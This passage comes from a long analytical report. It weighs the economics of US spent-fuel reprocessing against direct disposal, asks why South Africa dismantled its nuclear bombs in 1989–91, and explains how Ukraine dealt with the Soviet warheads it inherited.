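| Plutonium, P | −44 | 57 | 285 |
| Recovered uranium, U | 48 | 130 | 315 |
| Shortfall | 596 | 413 | 0 |

At the late-2026 uranium price, reprocessing would pay for itself if a plant could do it for about $590 a kilogram in 2003 dollars, or roughly $1,000 today. Most American utilities pay less than the market price for uranium because they buy it on long contracts. They paid an average of $58.46 a pound in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). At that price, the plutonium in the example is worth close to zero.

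Later studies mostly agreed with the 2003 result. In the journal version of *The Economics of Reprocessing Versus Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Bunn, Fetter and colleagues (2005) expected using fuel once to stay significantly cheaper than reprocessing for at least 50 years, even if nuclear power grew substantially. MIT's *The Future of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) also judged using fuel once preferable for the next several decades and expected no uranium shortage for much of the century.

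Advocates of recycling doubt that uranium will stay plentiful. *The Case for Commercial Recycling of Used Nuclear Fuel* (Leggett, Saunders and Thernstrom, 2026) estimates that known deposits would last about 90 years at the present rate of use. It counts 170 reactors under construction or planned, which would increase capacity by nearly half. On those figures the deposits would last about 60 years. But higher prices encourage companies to look for more deposits, and Bunn and colleagues estimated that tens of millions of tonnes would be recoverable at well below the breakeven price.

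Leggett and colleagues also repeat the 2003 breakeven price but wrongly describe it as ten times today's price. It was ten times the market price in 2003, but is now only about one and a half times the market price, without adjusting for inflation. This error makes their own case look weaker than it is.

### What reprocessing plants have cost

The figure of $1,000 a kilogram was low for the plants that existed in 2003. Bunn and colleagues estimated what a plant with the cost and capacity of THORP, Britain's reprocessing plant at Sellafield, would have to charge under different owners. A government would have to charge about $1,350. A regulated utility, which pays taxes and must offer its investors a return, would have to charge more than $2,000, and a private company with no guaranteed income more than $3,000. Tax makes a large difference because the company must pay it before paying investors.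 If investors need $100 million a year and the tax rate is a third, the plant has to earn $150 million before tax.

THORP and UP3, a French reprocessing plant at La Hague, avoided most of these charges because their customers paid for construction in advance. Foreign utilities accepted those terms because their own laws required them to reprocess and no one else offered the service. By 2003 that market had gone, and the same companies could not get similar terms when they built MOX fuel plants. THORP stopped reprocessing in 2018, after completing its contracts. Britain was left with about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium. In January 2025 the government decided to turn it into a stable form for burial instead of using it as fuel, evidently judging that the plutonium it already had was not worth making into MOX.

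France still reprocesses at La Hague, but this is weak evidence that a new plant would pay, because the French have already built their plants and need only cover the cost of running them. A study for the French prime minister in 2000 compared reprocessing all of the country's ordinary spent fuel with never having started. According to Bunn and colleagues, it found that never starting would have saved France tens of billions of dollars and cut the cost of generating electricity by more than 5 per cent. An OECD study in 1994 found a smaller gap, with total fuel costs about 14 per cent higher for reprocessing.

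Japan's plant at Rokkasho was due to open in 1997. In August 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. Bunn and colleagues had expected reprocessing there to cost more than $2,000 a kilogram even if the plant's investors earned nothing. The utilities that largely own the plant had another reason to build it, because they faced legal and political pressure to remove spent fuel from the pools at their reactors and could send it to Rokkasho.

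In 2007 the US Department of Energy began building a plant at Savannah River to turn 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium into MOX fuel. Its construction cost estimate rose from $4.8 billion in 2007 to $17.2 billion in 2016, and it cancelled the project in 2018. Cothron (2025), in *Recycling Reconsidered*, calls this a reprocessing plant, but it would only have made fuel from plutonium that the government had separated decades earlier. R in the breakeven condition was therefore zero, and the project still failed. The comparison is not exact, because weapons plutonium requires heavy security and American builders had no recent experience with this kind of plant. Even so, the project suggests that the $1,500 allowed for making MOX fuel was optimistic, at least for the first American plant.

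### How much the waste reduction is worth

Cothron says that recycling can cut the volume of spent fuel by up to 80 per cent and its radiotoxicity, the harm it would do if people swallowed or inhaled it, by 90 per cent. Both figures come from Orano, which runs the reprocessing plant at La Hague. Cothron was writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, with advice from companies that plan to recycle spent fuel.

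The volume figure is plausible, since nearly all of the spent fuel is uranium, which is only mildly radioactive. Removing it leaves much less material for deep burial, as long as the uranium is used or stored. But volume is a poor guide to how large a repository has to be, because operators must space the waste packages so that their heat does not make the surrounding rock too hot. After PUREX, the waste still contains the fission products that produce most of the early heat. Cothron proposes extracting strontium-90 and americium-241 as well, which would make the remaining waste much cooler. Bunn and colleagues warned that these additional separations would cost substantially more than ordinary reprocessing. A reprocessing plant also produces intermediate- and low-level waste, which costs money to dispose of.

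Radiotoxicity falls by 90 per cent only if reactors eventually destroy the plutonium, which makes up most of the long-term hazard. Present-day reactors can use the plutonium once, as MOX fuel, and the spent MOX still contains plenty of it. Bunn and colleagues assumed that spent MOX would cost no more to bury than ordinary spent fuel. This assumption favours reprocessing, because spent MOX gives off more heat. Leggett and colleagues cite a 2014 study for the Department of Energy that compared thousands of possible fuel cycles. Several of the best combined fast reactors with continuous recycling of uranium, plutonium and other heavy elements. The waste argument for reprocessing therefore depends on building many fast reactors and running them for decades.

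Reprocessing saves a modest amount on disposal, which Bunn and colleagues put at about $200 per kilogram of spent fuel, half the cost of burying it. With uranium at $50, the saving would have to reach $630 for reprocessing to break even, so it would have lost money even if its waste had cost nothing to bury.

A smaller repository may bring more political benefit than financial savings. In 2010 the government stopped work on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site it had chosen, and no state is eager to host a replacement. Leggett and colleagues argue that recycling would make this problem easier by reducing the amount of waste that needs permanent disposal. They accept the conclusion of the National Academies' 2023 study that the country could safely bury all its spent fuel without recycling. The same study found that switching to advanced reactors and recycling would not solve the waste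 problem, though it favoured more research on reprocessing. Countries that reprocess still need a repository, and France, which does so, is planning one.

### Energy security and new reactors

Advocates also argue that reprocessing would make the United States less dependent on Russia. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers until 2027. Russia has 44 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to Leggett and colleagues. EIA reports that Russia still supplied 26 per cent of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2025. Uranium itself is less of a worry, since the largest suppliers are Canada, Kazakhstan and Australia.

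MOX fuel would reduce the risk because it replaces both mined and enriched uranium. But a plant needs six kilograms of spent fuel to make one kilogram of MOX, so plutonium from the existing reactors could replace only about a sixth of their yearly fuel. Adding recovered uranium would raise the share somewhat. There are other ways to reduce the risk. American companies held 170 million pounds of uranium at the end of 2025, about four times what reactors loaded that year, and the government is paying for new enrichment plants. Anyone making the security case for reprocessing would have to show that it costs less than a larger stockpile or more enrichment.

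The case for reprocessing is stronger with some reactors that companies are now designing. Many need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5 to 20 per cent uranium-235 and which only Russia produces commercially. Leggett and colleagues suggest that plutonium and other heavy elements from spent fuel could replace HALEU in some reactors until American plants can make enough.

Used HALEU may be worth recycling. Leggett and colleagues cite a 2024 study for the Department of Energy which found that recycling it is cheaper than using it once if the used fuel still contains more than 7 per cent uranium-235. Ordinary spent fuel contains about 1 per cent. Uranium recovered from used HALEU would be richer than the fresh fuel that most reactors load today, so U would be far larger than in the 2003 example. That is a good argument for reprocessing once reactors that run on HALEU have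 produced a lot of used fuel, which will take many years.

Whether recycling in fast reactors pays depends on what the reactors cost to build. Bunn and colleagues calculated that if a fast reactor cost $200 more per kilowatt than an ordinary one, or $200 million more for a one-gigawatt reactor, recycling would break even at a uranium price of $340 a kilogram. If the two cost the same, the breakeven price would be $140, almost exactly the late-2026 price in 2003 dollars. These figures assume that the plutonium for the first load of fuel is free and that fast-reactor fuel costs no extra to make or reprocess. Engineers have traditionally expected fast reactors to cost more to build.

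Reprocessing could also become cheaper. Several American companies favour pyroprocessing, which separates spent fuel with electricity in molten salt and does not produce pure plutonium. Leggett and colleagues give an estimate of $0.5 billion to $1 billion for a plant that could handle 400 tonnes a year. If a company had to recover about 21 per cent of that each year, the rate Bunn and colleagues used for a private venture, construction would add $260 to $520 to the price of reprocessing each kilogram. Reprocessing ordinary fuel breaks even today at about $1,000 per kilogram, so that would leave room for wages, maintenance and eventual clean-up. The comparison is rough, since pyroprocessing would mainly supply fast reactors.

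If the estimate is right, the economics have changed. But Idaho National Laboratory's 30 years of pyroprocessing have been on a much smaller scale, and no one has run a production-sized plant. Estimates for unbuilt nuclear plants have a poor record, including the one for the MOX plant. The reactor company Oklo plans a recycling plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the first phase of a fuel centre costing up to $1.68 billion.

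Cothron adds that plants could sell isotopes, such as strontium-90 for long-lived batteries and caesium-137 for cancer treatment. Those sales would be another benefit on the right-hand side of the breakeven condition. They could make a real difference to one small plant, but a few plants might soon produce more than hospitals and battery makers want to buy.

### Why no American company built a plant after 1981

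The United States has built no new reprocessing plants since Reagan lifted the restrictions, and the obvious explanation is that reprocessing was unprofitable. Uranium was cheap for most of that time, and the calculations above suggest that a private plant would have lost money on every kilogram it reprocessed.

But companies may also have stayed away because of the risk that a later government would stop a plant after investors had paid for it. After what happened at Barnwell, investors would have wanted a higher return, which would raise the price of reprocessing. Bunn and colleagues noted that their estimate for a private plant left this risk out. A technology that would have been profitable under a steady policy could therefore look uneconomic because of the government's past behaviour, and we cannot tell from the lack of plants which cause mattered more.

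Federal law also weakened the incentive to reprocess. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the government responsible for burying spent fuel, in return for fees from utilities. The government has no repository, so it compensates utilities for storing the fuel themselves. It has paid out more than $11.1 billion, according to Cothron, and expects to owe at least $44.5 billion more. A utility that sent its fuel for reprocessing would save the government money but keep little of the saving, so for that utility D is close to zero. In the simplified example, this raises the breakeven uranium price from $332 to $615. If the government also took the waste from reprocessing without charge, as Cothron recommends, the breakeven price would be about $520. A utility might therefore have had no reason to pay for reprocessing even if it had been worthwhile for the country.

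Experience abroad helps separate these explanations, because French, British and Japanese plants did not face American policy risk or waste law. They went ahead only because customers paid in advance or utilities needed somewhere to send their spent fuel. Policy risk also cannot explain the whole gap, because even a government-owned plant with low-interest financing and no taxes would have had to charge $1,350 a kilogram in 2003 dollars, more than twice what would break even at today's uranium price. Policy risk and waste law probably made a bad investment worse, but companies would most likely have stayed away even without them. The evidence is strong for ordinary reactors and PUREX plants but much weaker for pyroprocessing and fast reactors, because nobody yet knows what a full-sized plant would cost. A 2025 executive order has put federal policy behind recycling again.

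## Why South Africa scrapped its weapons

The value of South Africa's bombs to its government depended on what its leaders expected the bombs to do for them, and on whether they still needed that in 1989. The written evidence is thin. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe a dismantling plan that included destroying every document about the programme. Some records survived, as Harris notes in *South Africa nuclear weapons and secrecy*, but much of the story rests on the memories of officials who later had good reason to play down what they had wanted the bombs for.

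### What the weapons were for

Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority governed a black majority that could not vote in national elections. Until the mid-1970s, the Portuguese colonies of Angola and Mozambique, along with white-ruled Rhodesia, shielded the country to the north. A coup ended Portugal's dictatorship in 1974, and both colonies became independent in 1975 under governments friendly to the Soviet Union. Cuba sent troops to Angola, eventually 50,000, with Soviet weapons. South Africa was fighting the Namibian independence movement SWAPO in Angola and in Namibia, a territory it controlled. At home, the African National Congress (ANC), a banned anti-apartheid movement, carried out sabotage.

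South African leaders believed that nobody would come to their aid. They had invaded Angola in 1975 with what they took to be American encouragement, and Congress had then cut off aid to the groups fighting there. American nuclear policy isolated them further. The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1976. After Congress passed the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, the United States refused to release uranium it had enriched for a South African power station, but still demanded payment for the work. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), argued that such measures pushed Pretoria towards the bomb and deprived Washington of what little leverage it had.

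The programme was well under way by then. It had grown out of research on nuclear explosives for mining and construction, which a minister approved in 1971. Engineers began an underground test site in the Kalahari desert in 1974. The government abandoned it in August 1977 after the Soviet Union found it by satellite and the superpowers protested. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, but Stumpf said the official purpose changed from peaceful to military only in about 1977.

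By 1989 South Africa had six finished devices and an incomplete seventh. De Klerk said that seven was the minimum for a test and a credible deterrent afterwards. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) put the yield of each at 10 to 18 kilotons, similar to the Hiroshima bomb, and the total cost at about 750 million rand, less than half a per cent of the defence budget. The ANC doubted the cost figure because the Atomic Energy Corporation alone had received up to 980 million rand a year.

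South African planners intended to use this arsenal in three stages. In the first, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory or Namibia, it would move to the second stage and privately tell the United States and perhaps other Western powers. If they did not step in, it would move to the third and announce the weapons publicly or test one underground. André Buys, who led the working group on nuclear strategy at Armscor, the state arms company, told Bell (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, that the plan also included a mock attack, in which an aircraft would set off a bomb over the ocean 1,000 kilometres to the south. Planners discussed a fourth stage, using the weapons against invading troops, but politicians never approved it.

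The South African government therefore hoped to influence the United States at least as much as the Soviet Union. The United States badly wanted to prevent another country from testing a bomb openly. South African officials, who had watched the American response to India's nuclear programme, calculated that the United States might press the Soviet Union to restrain its allies, or even send military help, to stop a test. In practice, the government never moved beyond the first stage.

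Sources disagree about when the government adopted this strategy. Stumpf gives April 1978 and Foreign Affairs gives October 1978. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, relies on later interview research and dates it to 1986 or 1987. In that account, Buys's group began work only in 1983, because Buys worried that nobody had worked out a proper strategy. The government probably settled on the outline in 1978 and the details much later. If so, South Africa built several of its bombs before it had decided exactly how they would help.

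### Whether the bomb helped

Many former officials deny that the bomb gave South Africa political leverage. David Steward, de Klerk's chief of staff, told Bell that the idea was "completely cock-eyed". Bell distrusts such statements because giving up the weapons became part of South Africa's return to respectability, and argues that having them made the army bolder in Angola.

South African commanders wanted to hit SWAPO's bases in Angola harder, but they feared that Moscow would respond with troops and equipment that they could not match. The generals Bell interviewed said they had to keep operations short, stay near the border and avoid Soviet camps. A nuclear weapon that might bring in the United States if the war got out of hand would have made a bigger war less frightening. South Africa first had enough highly enriched uranium to test a device in November 1979, and its conduct changed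 at about that time. Bell lists three major operations in Angola in the three years before and fourteen in the three years after. The earlier ones stayed within about 75 kilometres of the border, except for one parachute raid. Later ones reached 300 kilometres or more. Operation Protea in 1981 used over 4,000 troops and left South African forces occupying part of an Angolan province.

Some evidence also comes from the Cuban side. Fidel Castro wrote that his troops moved at night in groups of no more than 1,000, spaced apart in case South Africa used nuclear weapons, but they still advanced. In 2010 Jorge Risquet, who had managed Cuba's African policy, told a South African diplomat that the Cubans believed South Africa had nuclear warheads for its artillery. It had none because its devices were too large, according to a non-proliferation programme's record of a 1993 workshop (PPNN, 1993).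 South Africa's ambiguity had led the Cubans to imagine a more useful arsenal than the real one.

Bell's case is plausible but far from proven. None of the officials said outright that the bomb had encouraged attacks. Bell infers this from their statements that they feared escalation and that the bomb gave them a way to control it. Defence spending had also risen sixfold during the 1970s, which could also explain the attacks. Bell answers that the 1975 invasion had already shown that the army could go deep into Angola, and that spending did not jump in 1979. But this does not address two political changes. In 1978 P. W. Botha, who approved a more active role for the army, replaced the cautious John Vorster as prime minister, and in 1981 the friendlier Reagan administration took office in Washington. Either change could have made South Africa bolder without the bomb.

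The weapons also did not keep Soviet and Cuban forces away. The Soviet Union sent Angola more tanks and missiles after South Africa's attacks, Cuba sent more troops, and by 1987 the two sides had fought to a stalemate at Cuito Cuanavale in southern Angola. The bomb's only military benefit, if it had any, was some extra freedom to attack in Angola, which would be worth nothing once the war ended.

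### From doubts to a decision

P. W. Botha, who became state president in 1984, limited the arsenal before anyone proposed scrapping it. In September 1985 he confirmed the ceiling of seven devices and restricted work on more advanced types, which Stumpf later saw as possibly the first sign of the reversal. Yet by 1989 Armscor had a new $10 million weapons plant and plans for a nuclear missile, according to Babbage. A team had also returned to the Kalahari in 1987 to inspect the test shafts, because the third stage of the strategy might still require a test.

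In July 1988 Pretoria asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for talks on joining the NPT. It was worried that the fighting in Angola could escalate badly, and negotiations to end the war were already under way. Two months later someone in the foreign ministry wrote a memo arguing against the weapons. Van Wyk and Möser found the unsigned memo in the ministry's archive and think the author was either the foreign minister, Pik Botha (no relation to the president), or his senior official, since nobody else in the ministry belonged to the committee that ran the programme. The memo supports Pik Botha's later claim that he had urged both presidents to give up the bomb.

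The author considered and rejected three reasons for having nuclear weapons. The first was that South Africa might eventually use them, but there were no suitable targets in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa", the fallout would harm the whole region, and the world's reaction would destroy the government that gave the order. The second was deterrence, but the weapons had not deterred the ANC's attacks, foreign boycotts or sanctions. The third was national pride, but the author thought that admitting to the bomb would only show how desperate the country had become.

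Planners had based the three-stage strategy on the expectation that revealing the bomb would bring the West to South Africa's side. The memo's author expected the superpowers to respond with pre-emptive action against South Africa instead. On that view, the government had spent ten years building weapons that would become more dangerous to South Africa in the very emergency they were meant for. Armscor and the AEC disagreed. Both still favoured military uses of nuclear energy, and Armscor wanted to develop the weapons further.

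Events then removed much of the reason for the argument. On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed accords in New York under which Namibia would become independent and Cuban troops would leave Angola. In January 1989 P. W. Botha had a stroke. He gave up the leadership of the ruling National Party to F. W. de Klerk and resigned as president in August. The foreign ministry, which the generals had sidelined for ten years, gained influence because its minister, Pik Botha, had led the negotiations.

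De Klerk became president in September 1989 after a general election and almost at once set up a committee of senior officials and ministers to review the weapons. Stumpf recalled that de Klerk said at the first meeting that he would restore the country's international standing and that the weapons were in the way. There was "no debate about the decision", only about how to carry it out. Babbage, drawing on the same interview research, reports that de Klerk picked a chairman he knew opposed the programme.

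In November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall fell, the committee recommended dismantling the bombs, and de Klerk told the AEC, Armscor and the army to end the programme. The enrichment plant that had made the HEU closed on 1 February 1990. The next day de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and announced that Nelson Mandela would go free. On 26 February he gave the written order to destroy the bombs. Technicians began in July and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991.

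South Africa could have joined the NPT as soon as it had dismantled its last bomb, but the government had to persuade its own supporters. Right-wing whites opposed de Klerk's reforms and might have treated the treaty as another surrender. *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991* (Möser, 2024) shows how the foreign ministry involved neighbouring countries so that, if they joined too, de Klerk could present signing as a gain for South Africa's security. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to press the neighbours to join, according to *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, MacKinnon's (2025) review of Möser's book.

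Pretoria announced on 28 June 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President George H. W. Bush praised the decision the same day and urged the remaining states in the region to follow (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library 1991). South Africa became a member on 10 July. It got some rewards, such as an end to American nuclear sanctions, but it had not bargained hard for them. Niel Barnard, head of the National Intelligence Service, told Möser that he and others had drawn up a "wish list" of what the West should give in return. Nobody ever passed it to the American or British government.

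### Rival explanations

De Klerk told parliament in 1993 that by 1989 a nuclear deterrent had become "superfluous". The timing supports him, since the Cubans were leaving, Soviet aid was shrinking and South Africa's part in the Angolan war was ending. Buys, who had no wish to disown the programme, was happy with the decision because "the threat has disappeared". Möser also names the end of the Cold War as the main cause. Liberman drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001). He agrees that the dates fit but finds the security explanation weak, because the threat had always been remote and nuclear weapons were of limited use against it.

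The reduced threat explains why de Klerk no longer needed the bombs, but he could have left the six weapons in their vaults and kept them secret. Babbage notes that the programme had cost only about 70 million rand a year, and she cites Liberman's judgement that keeping a few weapons would not have endangered the country. De Klerk must have had another reason to destroy them, and to do it quickly.

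De Klerk said South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because they had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. South Africa had lost its seat on the IAEA's board in 1977 and had been shut out of the agency's General Conference since 1979. It could not legally join the NPT while it had nuclear weapons. Pik Botha had told de Klerk that to repair relations with the world he needed to release Mandela and give up the bomb. Babbage objects that other countries shunned South Africa because of apartheid, so ending apartheid would have been enough. De Klerk's reforms had already transformed foreign opinion by early 1990, more than a year before South Africa joined the treaty. Similarly, Möser argues in *Disarmament dividend* (2025) that a promise to lift sanctions has little force when a country is under sanctions for several reasons.

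The objection shows that disarmament was not enough to end South Africa's isolation, but de Klerk may still have thought it necessary. If inspectors or journalists had found hidden bombs after he had promised a new beginning, the discovery could have ruined the reputation he was trying to build. The United States may also have pressed South Africa directly. Purkitt and Burgess (2002) claim in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions* that Washington threatened to treat the country as a hostile nation if it kept the weapons, but Babbage notes that much of the evidence comes from one South African academic, Renfrew Christie.

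The agencies that made the weapons also seemed to have changed their minds. By 1989 Armscor thought that satellites and conventional missiles had a better future, van Wyk and Möser report. The AEC found that its enriched uranium was too expensive for the world market and began to favour the NPT. These changes help explain why nobody fought de Klerk's decision, but they probably did not cause it. Both agencies still held their earlier positions in September 1988. The record of the AEC's new position comes from a lunch on 14 November 1989, two months after de Klerk had made his intentions clear, so its managers may have been adapting to a new president. Liberman found some evidence for a bureaucratic explanation, but concluded that politicians were decisive in both building and scrapping the weapons.

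De Klerk claimed to have had moral doubts for years. He said it was "meaningless" to use such a bomb in a bush war and unspeakable to think of destroying a neighbour's city. Van Wyk and Möser are somewhat suspicious of this, remarking that he "played the moral card". They list him, as the minister responsible for mining, as a member of the committee that oversaw the programme under P. W. Botha. Foreign Affairs says that those in charge took every decision unanimously, so his objections, if he had any, did not stop him from going along. His speed in 1989 is better evidence of his doubts, since a president with many urgent problems would hardly have started with this one unless he cared about it. Purkitt and Burgess criticise Liberman for neglecting the psychology of the leaders.

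Babbage prefers a less flattering explanation, that de Klerk destroyed the bombs because he knew the ANC would probably win a free election and he never wanted it to control them. The NPT would then bind his successors. Babbage borrows the idea from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies join human rights courts to tie the hands of later governments. It would explain why de Klerk acted so soon and why he also destroyed the blueprints. He told reporters in 1993 that the country "will never be able to build a nuclear device again", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. Many in the ANC believed this explanation. Inter Press Service quotes a South African analyst who thought that Jacob Zuma, then president, and most of his senior colleagues did.

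The people closest to the decision disagree about whether fear of the ANC inheriting the weapons was a motive. Van Wyk and Möser point out that de Klerk never mentioned it as a concern or a motive. Stumpf said "This was not the factor", and he never got the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly. Stumpf thought handing over power to a black majority was complicated enough without having to hand over bombs as well. Barnard, however, worried that the weapons would end up with the ANC, partly because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, and he called this "an important reason for dismantling the nuclear arsenal". The AEC had also wanted South Africa to join the NPT soon because the ANC might take power.

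Barnard's admission proves that the motive existed in the government, but not that it influenced de Klerk. MacKinnon writes that Möser found no evidence of it in the archives or in his interviews, and that his book makes little use of ANC sources. The government's handling of the HEU from the bombs counts against Babbage's argument. It kept the HEU, which is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain, and left it under international inspection for the next government to inherit. A government determined to deny the ANC a bomb would have tried harder to sell the HEU abroad or dilute it.

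Babbage's theory and Stumpf's account both start from the coming change of government. De Klerk could have wanted the weapons gone before the ANC took power even if he did not think it reckless. Liberman finds partial support for security, bureaucratic interests and international pressure as explanations, but the evidence does not show exactly how much each contributed. The bombs probably had some value in 1981, but the most likely explanation is that peace in Angola had left them with almost no use by 1989, while de Klerk's plans for the country had made them a serious embarrassment.

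### Who knew and who was never asked

P. W. Botha chaired the small committee of ministers and agency heads that ran the programme from 1978. Other ministers learned of the programme only if they needed to know. About 400 people worked on the weapons at any one time, and about 1,000 in all. Arming a bomb required four codes. Three officials held one each, and only the head of government knew the fourth.

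Parliament did not know about the weapons, so it could not vote on building or destroying them. White voters did not know about the arsenal either when they voted in September 1989, and de Klerk's party won with a smaller share of the vote than in 1987. Black South Africans had no vote. De Klerk also did not consult the ANC. A retired general, Constand Viljoen, later claimed that Mandela had been fully briefed and had pressed for dismantling, but van Wyk and Möser think this highly doubtful.

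The officials who recommended dismantling the bombs also advised keeping the matter secret. South Africa was going through a tense political transition. When it joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA was focused on Iraq, and Pretoria feared that a confession would bring it similarly harsh treatment, according to the PPNN record. The treaty did not require new members to disclose weapons they no longer had, and Pik Botha acknowledged only that the country had the potential to build a bomb.

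The government kept this silence until outside suspicion began to damage it. The ANC and American officials suspected that Pretoria had hidden bomb parts or uranium, and in December 1992 the ANC warned publicly that government secrecy would hold the country hostage to a nuclear threat. De Klerk complained that such allegations were becoming a campaign that harmed the AEC's export business. On 24 March 1993 he called a joint session of parliament. Most members and journalists expected news about the constitutional talks, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023). He told them about the six bombs. The CIA's *South Africa*, a brief written the next day, described the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad.

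De Klerk told parliament that "South Africa's hands are clean" and that the country had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from abroad. But according to the transcript of a secret 1988 trial, cited by Babbage, South Africa obtained 30 grams of tritium, a material for nuclear weapons, from Israel in 1977. Asked why earlier governments had not been candid, de Klerk described their answers as neither lies nor the full truth. The ANC, which would win the country's first democratic election a year later, said the speech had brought people "one step closer to the truth", according to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*.

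## How Ukraine gave up the arsenal it inherited

Unlike South Africa's government, which had built its own bombs and could have used them, Ukraine's government inherited Soviet weapons that Moscow could still launch. Ukrainian leaders had promised in a 1990 declaration to make the country non-nuclear, and they never withdrew the promise. But from December 1991 to December 1994 they argued with Russia and the United States about who owned the weapons, what Ukraine should get for them and how quickly they should be removed.

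Much of the evidence comes from two writers. Steven Pifer, a State Department official who took part in the talks, recounted them from the American side in *The Trilateral Process* (2011). Mariana Budjeryn, a Harvard researcher, has worked through Ukrainian archives and interviewed many of the people involved. They agree on most of the story, but Pifer has corrected Budjeryn on who held the warheads.

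### What was on Ukrainian soil

Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles in underground silos. The 46 SS-24s had ten warheads each and the 130 older SS-19s had six each, for a total of 1,240. Ukraine also inherited 44 long-range bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. Pifer puts the overall total at about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined.

The count of shorter-range tactical weapons is less certain. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives 2,275, Pifer gives about 2,500, and Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, give 2,883. The Soviet army began taking them to Russia before the Soviet Union formally ended. Ukraine's first president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted the transfers in February 1992, saying he had no proof Russia was dismantling the weapons. He let them resume in April, after Russia agreed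 to let Ukrainians watch.

Kravchuk visited Washington in early May and told reporters that about half the tactical weapons had left Ukraine. The next day he said all of them had, except those of the Black Sea Fleet, which Russia and Ukraine both claimed. Either his defence ministry had not told him or the Russians had not told the ministry. The episode left Ukrainian officials determined to have a say over the strategic weapons.

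### Who could launch the missiles and who held the warheads

Moscow had operational control of the warheads in Ukraine, meaning it could order and carry out a launch. Kyiv had physical custody, meaning it held and guarded them.

Under an agreement that the former Soviet republics signed on 30 December 1991, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, could use nuclear weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A special telephone line connected the four leaders, but only Yeltsin had the briefcase and code that activated the launch system. Kazakhstan's president told a French minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had secretly decreed that he could skip the consultation in an emergency.

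Kravchuk worried that Moscow might fire missiles from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. He wanted a "blocking button", but in April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that made missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could install one without Russian help. By September he had settled for a spoken code, which he shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, commander of the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to obey a launch order from Moscow without it.

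Budjeryn called this a "procedural veto" in her 2022 book *Inheriting the Bomb*, because it depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty and no device would have stopped him. Pifer remembered Ukrainian officials describing a stronger veto, under which the missiles could not be launched unless Kravchuk gave his own order. He raised the difference in a forum on the book in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Budjeryn replied that the two accounts match, since the spoken code was Kravchuk's order. Under either account, Kravchuk might have been able to prevent a launch but could not start one.

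Pifer's other objection was about custody of the warheads, and Budjeryn accepted that she had been wrong. In her book, she wrote that Ukrainians guarded the warhead stores at the missile and bomber bases, while Moscow kept the three central stores. The State Department had believed something similar until autumn 1993, when Ukrainian officials told the Americans that only Ukrainians guarded the warheads. Retired Russian officers confirmed this to Pifer in 2008 and 2019. Budjeryn then found that Mykola Filatov, who had commanded a missile division in Ukraine, had written in his memoir that the central stores passed to Ukraine's armed forces in 1992.

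Because Ukraine had custody of the strategic warheads, Russia could not just collect them, as it had largely done with the tactical ones. Budjeryn thinks this strengthens her argument that Ukraine had more freedom to decide than most accounts suggest. But custody did not give Ukraine a usable arsenal. Although Russian officers trusted their former colleagues to look after the warheads, they had removed the firing devices from those in storage.

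### What an independent deterrent would have needed

Shortly after independence, senior officers of the missile army spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials discussing what it would take to keep a nuclear force. They concluded that the technical problems were daunting and that the cost would be billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government never mentioned the review in public, and Pifer suspects it did not want to weaken its bargaining position.

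To deter Russia on its own, Ukraine would have needed several things that it did not have:

- **Launch control.** Western analysts thought that Ukraine could take over the missiles' launch systems in 6 to 18 months.
- **Missiles with a suitable range.** The SS-24s could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so Moscow was too near. The SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they depended on Russian maintenance and were due to wear out by 1998.
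- **Replacement warheads.** The existing ones would last another 5 to 10 years. Ukraine mined uranium, but it had no enrichment plant, reprocessing plant or warhead factory.
- **Confidence that the warheads worked.** Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests.
- **Protection against a first strike.** It lacked early-warning satellites, and its silos would have been easy targets for Russia's much larger force.

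Budjeryn has argued that the missiles' long range left Ukraine with few useful targets, and asked whether a threat to Vladivostok would have been credible (Giacomo 2022, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*). That goes a little far, since a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres still put large Siberian cities such as Novosibirsk within reach. But a force that could not threaten Moscow would have been a weak deterrent, and it would have been expensive. Ukraine's space agency estimated in 1993 that launch control for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected reprocessing material from old warheads to cost another $400 million to $500 million a year, at a time when the economy was collapsing.

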